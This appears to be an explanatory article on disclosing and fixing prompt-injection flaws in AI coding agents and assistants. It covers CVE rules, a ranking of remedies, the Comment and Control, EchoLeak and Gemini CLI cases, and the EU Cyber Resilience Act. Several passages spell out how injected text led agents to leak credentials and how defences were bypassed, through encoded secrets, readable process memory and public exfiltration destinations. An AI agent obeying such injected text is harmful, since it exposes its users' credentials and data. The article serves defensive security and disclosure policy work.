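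The tests give consistent results. Replacing one Gemini model with another would not change what the key can do, and the problem appears on any website with the same combination of settings. This matches the first row of the table, where the cause can be a shared component other than the model. Here, that component is the system that decides which services a key can use.

Google is more clearly at fault than the provider in either of the other disputes, because it made a safe practice unsafe without telling the people who followed it. Google can block the exposed keys it knows about, but customers still have to find any others in their own pages, replace them and restrict the new ones.

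### Passing on a flaw that many applications share

A researcher who finds a flaw in one wrapper may suspect that hundreds of others have it. After reporting it to the wrapper's developer, the researcher can use the two tests to decide who else should know. If the attack also works in other applications that use the same model, the provider should get its own report, with the results for each application and model. If the attack instead works across applications that share a library, the library's maintainers should get the report.

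Under CVE rule 4.3.1, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that receives a private report covered only by another CNA's scope should notify that CNA or refer the researcher to it. If the developer of an email assistant and its model provider are both CNAs, and the developer receives a report that concerns only the model, the developer should notify the provider or refer the researcher there rather than just close the report.

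Reporting one flaw to several companies can easily produce several CVE IDs for it. CNAs that know about the same unpublished vulnerability should work together to assign the ID. They should also ask the researcher whether anyone else has already received a request for an ID. Researchers can save time by listing in their first message every company they contacted, the date and any ID already reserved.

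These rules mostly direct information upstream, from an application's developer to the maker of a component it uses. They include no instruction to warn every developer who builds on a component, and an outside researcher usually has no list of those developers. A model provider knows who its API customers are because it bills them, so it could send them all the same warning without revealing their identities to the researcher or to each other.

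A message to thousands of developers will not stay secret for long, so if the provider can fix the flaw in its API, it should do so before sending a detailed warning. If only the developers can fix it, the provider could first tell a small group whose applications have the most dangerous tools, then give everyone else the remedy and the technical details together. The provider may not know what tools its customers have connected, so it might have to ask them or infer this from their requests.

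When the provider considers the behaviour intended, the researcher has to contact the developers directly, as OX did. It makes sense to start with applications that can run commands or send data out, since the same injected text does less harm in a program that only displays a summary. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact some of the other developers. The researcher should include the provider's refusal in each report so that developers know not to wait for an upstream fix.

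## What counts as a fix and who must be told

After the invoice leak, the developer of the email assistant could add a warning to its help pages or remove the assistant's ability to send mail. The developer might close the report after either change, but only the second would stop the next attacker. The choice also affects who needs to hear about the flaw, because a remedy that depends on users can't help those who don't know about it.

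### Five kinds of remedy

The table ranks five remedies for the invoice leak, from weakest to strongest, by what each one removes.

| Remedy | What it removes | If the attacker rewords the message |
|---|---|---|
| A warning in the documentation | Nothing in the product | The attack works on anyone who has not acted on the warning |
| An input filter | Messages that match known patterns | The attack often works again |
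| A model update | Part of the model's tendency to obey hidden text | The attack works less often, by an unknown amount |
| A confirmation step | Sending without the user's knowledge | The attack fails if the user reads the screen |
| Taking away the tool, secret or data path | The means of causing the harm | The attack fails, unless another route remains |

A warning can be a reasonable fix when the customer controls the dangerous setting, such as whether an agent reads text from strangers. It is a poor fix for the email assistant, which has to read mail from strangers to be useful.

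An input filter that looks for phrases such as "send the invoices" will miss paraphrases. Filters are better at catching features that don't depend on wording, such as invisible Unicode tag characters.

A model update is harder to assess because nobody can list every wording of the attack that still works. Even a low remaining success rate may be enough for an attacker who can retry freely. A later update may also bring the problem back. Some providers let developers keep using an older version of a model, so the improvement may not reach a wrapper until its developer switches versions.

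A confirmation step works against any wording of an attack if ordinary code enforces it. It fails if the user approves without reading, or if the code acts before the user answers, as in the Notion case. It also doesn't help in an automated job that nobody is watching.

If the developer removes the sending tool, the assistant can't email the invoices, whatever the customer's message contains. The developer still has to check for other ways the data could get out, such as images whose web addresses carry it. Removing the tool also makes the product less useful, so a developer may prefer to limit the tool instead.

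Blocking one dangerous command works like a filter rather than the removal of a tool, because the attacker can often find another command that does the same thing. An allowlist, which permits only the few commands the product needs, is much closer to removal.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, Aonan Guan, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong disclosed an attack called Comment and Control. An outsider posts text on the code-sharing site GitHub that makes an AI agent reveal the credentials of the project it works on. The attack worked on three coding agents, all from companies that also supply models (GitHub belongs to Microsoft). The table combines Guan's post, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), with his later comments in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

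| Product | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | $500 | Called the problem a known architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

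#### The vendors' side

Anthropic replied that its product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". This is a defensible limit for a tool that checks changes from trusted colleagues. By default, GitHub also withholds a project's secrets from changes that outsiders submit from their own copies of the code, so this version of the attack can work only if the project grants access to those secrets.

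But Anthropic also rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, or critical, which would be an odd rating for a misuse that hardly any customer could run into. If Anthropic expected some customers to let the tool read strangers' text, a warning in the documentation was a weak response.

GitHub first closed the report, saying that the issue was known and that it could not reproduce the result. Guan replied with evidence from the product's code, which contained a filter meant to keep credentials away from the agent's commands. GitHub then reopened the report and paid the bounty. It still described the exposure as a known consequence of its design, but the exposure is still a vulnerability under the CVE rules.

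#### Whether the remedies hold

Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different text, because the agent kept more tools than a security review needs. He had not tried a full bypass after the change, so his claim is an inference, though a strong one. He notes in his post that the agent could get the same information without the blocked command. Google gave the Gemini agent new instructions but likewise left it with the same tools.

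GitHub had the most elaborate defences, with three layers outside the model, and Guan got past all of them:

- GitHub removed credentials from the environment where the agent ran commands, but other processes on the same machine still held them, and the agent could read those.
- A scanner checked the agent's changes for text that looked like a credential, but did not recognise it in a different encoding.
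- A firewall limited the agent's connections but allowed GitHub itself, where the attacker could read the result.

The first and third layers are incomplete attempts at the strongest remedy in the ranking. A secret is still exposed if the agent can reach another copy of it. Closing most data paths does little if a remaining path leads to a place strangers can read.

Project owners can reduce the harm without waiting for a vendor by limiting the credentials a job receives. Microsoft (2026), in an account of Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, explains that the machine running such a job may receive cloud credentials, keys for outside services and tokens for publishing software packages. An agent that only comments on code needs few of these, and an attacker can't steal the ones withheld from the job.

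According to The Next Web, none of the three vendors assigned a CVE ID or published an advisory for these flaws. Anthropic told Guan that its product was not built to resist injection, and GitHub said that its product had a known design weakness, both of which users would have needed to know.

### How to record an incomplete fix

Suppose the email assistant's developer releases version 2.1 with a filter for white text, and the CVE Record lists 2.1 as fixed. A week later, a researcher extracts the same invoices using grey text. Under rule 4.2.8, a CNA may treat the insecurity left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability. It may then assign a new ID or use the existing one.

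Keeping the old ID puts the history in one place, but the CNA has to correct the record to list 2.1 as affected. Customers who installed 2.1 and treated the flaw as fixed may not look at the record again. A new ID is more likely to trigger another alert, but it also suggests that researchers found a second flaw, when in fact the first was never fixed.

The old ID seems more accurate for the grey text, because getting past an imperfect filter does not normally count as a vulnerability under rule 4.1.6, and the invoice leak is the same as before. A new ID would make more sense if version 2.1 had added an approval screen and a coding mistake let some messages skip it, because the developer could fix that mistake separately.

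Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of the security company Novee repeatedly found flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code Action. Each time he reported one, Anthropic patched it and paid him a bounty, and the patch showed him where to look next. Meged argued that paying for each bypass separately lets a vendor consider a problem closed when the underlying weakness remains, though he did not think the fixes were careless.

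He locates the weakness in the harness, the code around the model that grants permissions and carries out actions. A harness may approve a read-only command, then publish the output by default. Each decision is reasonable alone, but together they leak the data. He wants the harness to check again when it uses a result, instead of relying on an earlier approval.

This is a more demanding standard than stopping the reported attack. For the email assistant, it would mean checking both whether the model may read an invoice and whether the invoice may go to this recipient. A vendor can still release a narrow patch to stop an attack quickly, but the advisory should describe the patch as partial and list the settings that reduce the remaining risk.

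### The two CVE Records of June 2026

Anthropic's and Google's coding tools each received a CVE ID in June 2026. Neither record describes Comment and Control.

#### Claude Code

CVE-2026-54316 concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), the agent could fetch any page on huggingface.co without asking the user, even if the user had restricted which tools it could run. Injected text could make it request files from an attacker's repository there. Hugging Face counts such requests as downloads, so an attacker could encode private data in the pattern of downloads. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 up to, but not including, 2.1.163.

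GitHub assigned the ID and gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.0. The approved destination was again a site where strangers could see what arrived. The allowlist was also too broad, since it approved a whole site where anyone can publish.

eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that Anthropic released multiple patches, and names this one ID. Someone who reads only the CVE Record would not learn how many rounds of repair came before it.

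#### Gemini CLI

Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, on 24 April 2026, nine days after Guan's post. The advisory credits researchers other than Guan and covers two flaws, which OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes. The first flaw was that when the tool ran in an automated job, it trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, so a stranger could propose a change that included settings that ran commands. Google changed the default so that someone has to mark the folder as trusted.

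Second, the tool did not enforce its detailed allowlist in a mode called "yolo". Even if a project allowed only the harmless command "echo", the agent could run any command, so injected text could make it run an attacker's code. Version 0.39.1 enforces the allowlist in that mode.

The matching CVE ID, CVE-2026-12537, came two months later. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), published on 24 June with a CVSS score of 10.0, describes only the settings-file flaw, which is conventional. It does not mention the ignored allowlist, the flaw that depended on prompt injection. The two flaws seem independently fixable, so they should have separate IDs under the CVE Program's rules.

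The record also leaves out a preview version, 0.40.0-preview.2, which the advisory lists as affected. The record's range stops at 0.39.1, and all other versions are marked unaffected by default. A scanner that relied on those fields would report the preview as safe.

#### Did practice change?

Practice had changed somewhat by August 2026. Two of the companies that reportedly published nothing for Comment and Control had public records for flaws in their agents, with affected versions and scores. Google had also changed a default setting. Under rule 4.1.3.6, when a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept that the vulnerability exists.

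But both records concern a specific mistake in ordinary code, with a version that fixes it, so they fit the existing system well. Comment and Control was partly a complaint that agents had too many tools and secrets, and there is still no sign that vendors routinely assign IDs for that kind of problem.

Fixes also don't always arrive before publication. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws that let a code repository received from someone else run commands through seven coding agents. Four of the flaws were still unpatched at publication. Users then need to be told what to avoid, since they have no new version to install.

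### EchoLeak and advisories for hosted services

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an email from a stranger could make Copilot leak private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to take any action. It still published CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025, with a CVSS score of 9.3.

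This followed Microsoft's policy, announced a year earlier, of issuing IDs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers don't need to act. Google Cloud adopted a similar policy in November 2024. Amazon Web Services declined to issue an ID or an advisory for the invisible-text flaw in Amazon Q Developer.

The contrast with GitHub is surprising because Microsoft owns both products. EchoLeak got a public record even though customers had nothing to change. The Copilot Agent flaw reportedly got none, though project owners could have reduced their own risk. One likely reason is that Microsoft had repaired EchoLeak and treated it as a vulnerability, while GitHub treated the Copilot Agent flaw as a limitation and had not repaired it.

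#### Reasons not to publish

Vendors have four main arguments against publishing when users need do nothing:

1. Security teams already receive more alerts than they can handle, and an alert with no action attached wastes their time.
2. Each record takes effort from CNAs that are short of staff.
3. A description may help attackers find the same flaw in other companies' products that are still exposed.
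4. Vendors that publish everything look less secure than vendors that publish nothing.

The first argument is weaker than it appears, because security teams can use the tag for exclusively hosted services to filter out those records. The third is more serious for wrappers, since one injected message may work on many of them. It supports delaying publication while other developers make repairs, and publishing a short description without the injected message, but not permanent silence. The fourth is a reason for more vendors to publish, though that doesn't help the first vendor to do so.

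#### Reasons to publish

A repair stops future leaks, but customers still need to know about past ones. A company that used the email assistant in March may need to search its logs, warn its own customers or replace passwords that appeared in old messages. It can't start any of this without the affected dates.

Publication also helps other developers. If the maker of a rival assistant reads that hidden text triggered the mail tool, it can add an approval step before anyone attacks its product. Researchers can also check a published fix, which matters when the fix is a filter or a model update that may only partly work.

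These benefits depend on how severe the flaw is. An advisory about a chatbot that can be made to write off-topic poems would help almost nobody. The best rule for hosted services is probably to publish an advisory when data may have leaked or an attacker may have acted with users' permissions. This is close to the CVE Program's standard of significant harm or a need for others to assess their risk, and somewhat broader than Microsoft's rule, which covers only critical flaws.

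#### Why pinned versions are different

Users who run a pinned version, meaning that they have set their software to keep using a particular release, have to choose a newer version to get a vendor's fix. Teams often pin versions in automated jobs so that an unexpected update doesn't break their work.

Google's automated action for Gemini CLI normally fetches the latest release, so most projects received the fix without doing anything. But Google told projects that pin a version to upgrade and review their settings. When Guan criticised the silence over Comment and Control, he was worried about users of pinned versions, because a scanner can't flag a flaw that has no ID or advisory.

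When a flaw has a public ID, these users' tools can alert them to it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists the Claude Code flaw in a database that software can use to check a project's components. An automatic scan could therefore alert a team that pinned an affected version, even if nobody on the team reads security news.

Even users who receive a fix automatically may have to act. According to Google's advisory, some jobs that relied on the old behaviour of Gemini CLI could fail without any message after the update. An engineer might then mark the folder as trusted to get the job running again, which would restore the danger if the job reads strangers' code. Google therefore asks users who handle untrusted text to follow its security guidance before they change that setting.

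Copied settings cause a similar problem. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had issued fixes, Novee found configurations similar to the vulnerable ones in more than 100 public repositories. Each of these projects has its own copy of the settings, so a vendor can repair its own repository and still leave them exposed.

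### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The CVE rules bind only members of the CVE Program. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, imposes legal duties on manufacturers of "products with digital elements". These are hardware and software products sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and "susceptibility" describes prompt injection quite well.

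#### Reporting attacks since September 2026

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. The duty also covers products placed on the market before the rest of the Act applies. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it on a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on her own test accounts does not meet that definition, so Guan's tests alone would not have triggered a report of Comment and Control.

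The manufacturer reports through a single platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has three deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware
- a final report within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available

Suppose the email assistant's developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 12 October 2026 that a criminal has used hidden text to steal a customer's invoices. If the product falls under the Act, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the developer adds an approval step on 20 October, the final report is due by 3 November. The Act refers to a "mitigating" measure as well as a corrective one, so a partial remedy may be enough to start the 14-day period for the final report.

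These reports go to authorities, not to the public. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the vulnerability and any steps they can take. If it doesn't do so in time, the national team may tell them itself. A vendor can therefore no longer fix an exploited flaw in a covered product without telling affected users.

A separate reporting duty covers severe security incidents. It has the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, and the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. Micro and small enterprises must also report, but authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline.

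#### Duties from December 2027

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need to have and enforce a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy and provide a contact address for reports. Once a security update is available, they must publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected products and what users should do. They may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the update.

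Article 13(6) also requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component it has integrated to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation where appropriate. For example, a developer who repairs a flaw in the open-source library that displays the assistant's images would have to share the repair with the library's maintainers. The CVE rules place a similar duty on suppliers, but only those that are CNAs.

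#### Hosted wrappers and model APIs

The Act covers a product and its "remote data processing". Processing falls under this term if it happens at a distance, the product needs it for one of its functions, and the software was designed and developed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility. The table below applies this definition to different forms of the email assistant.

| Part | Likely position under the Act |
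|---|---|
| An installed app or browser extension | Covered as a product |
| The developer's own server, if the app needs it | Covered as remote data processing |
| An assistant that people use only through a website | Usually not covered as a product |
| A model that another company runs and the app reaches through an API | Probably not part of the developer's product |
| A library or model file that the developer ships inside the app | Covered as a component |

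The Act could therefore cover a leak in an assistant with a phone app but not the same leak in one that exists only as a website. A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers many cloud services, but it applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations, so a three-person wrapper company could fall outside both laws.

The model API's status depends on the phrase "under its responsibility". A provider that designs a general model for thousands of customers is not doing so under the responsibility of the email assistant's developer. The answer might be different if the developer had commissioned a company to build and run a model specifically for the assistant. In either case, the developer remains responsible for its own app.

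It is also unclear whether the duty to report upstream covers hosted models. The Act refers to components "integrated" in the product, a term that easily fits a library or a downloaded model but is a stretch for a service on another company's servers. Article 26 requires the Commission to publish guidance on the Act's scope, focusing particularly on remote data processing, and this guidance could settle how far the Act applies to model APIs. A developer that discovers a serious flaw in the model should tell the provider whether or not the Act requires it.

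Model providers can be manufacturers themselves. A coding agent that Anthropic or Google supplies commercially in the EU for customers to install can be a covered product, even if the model behind it runs elsewhere. If a criminal used a flaw like those in Claude Code or Gemini CLI, the 24-hour deadline could then start. CISA had recorded no known exploitation of either flaw when the two CVE Records appeared in June.
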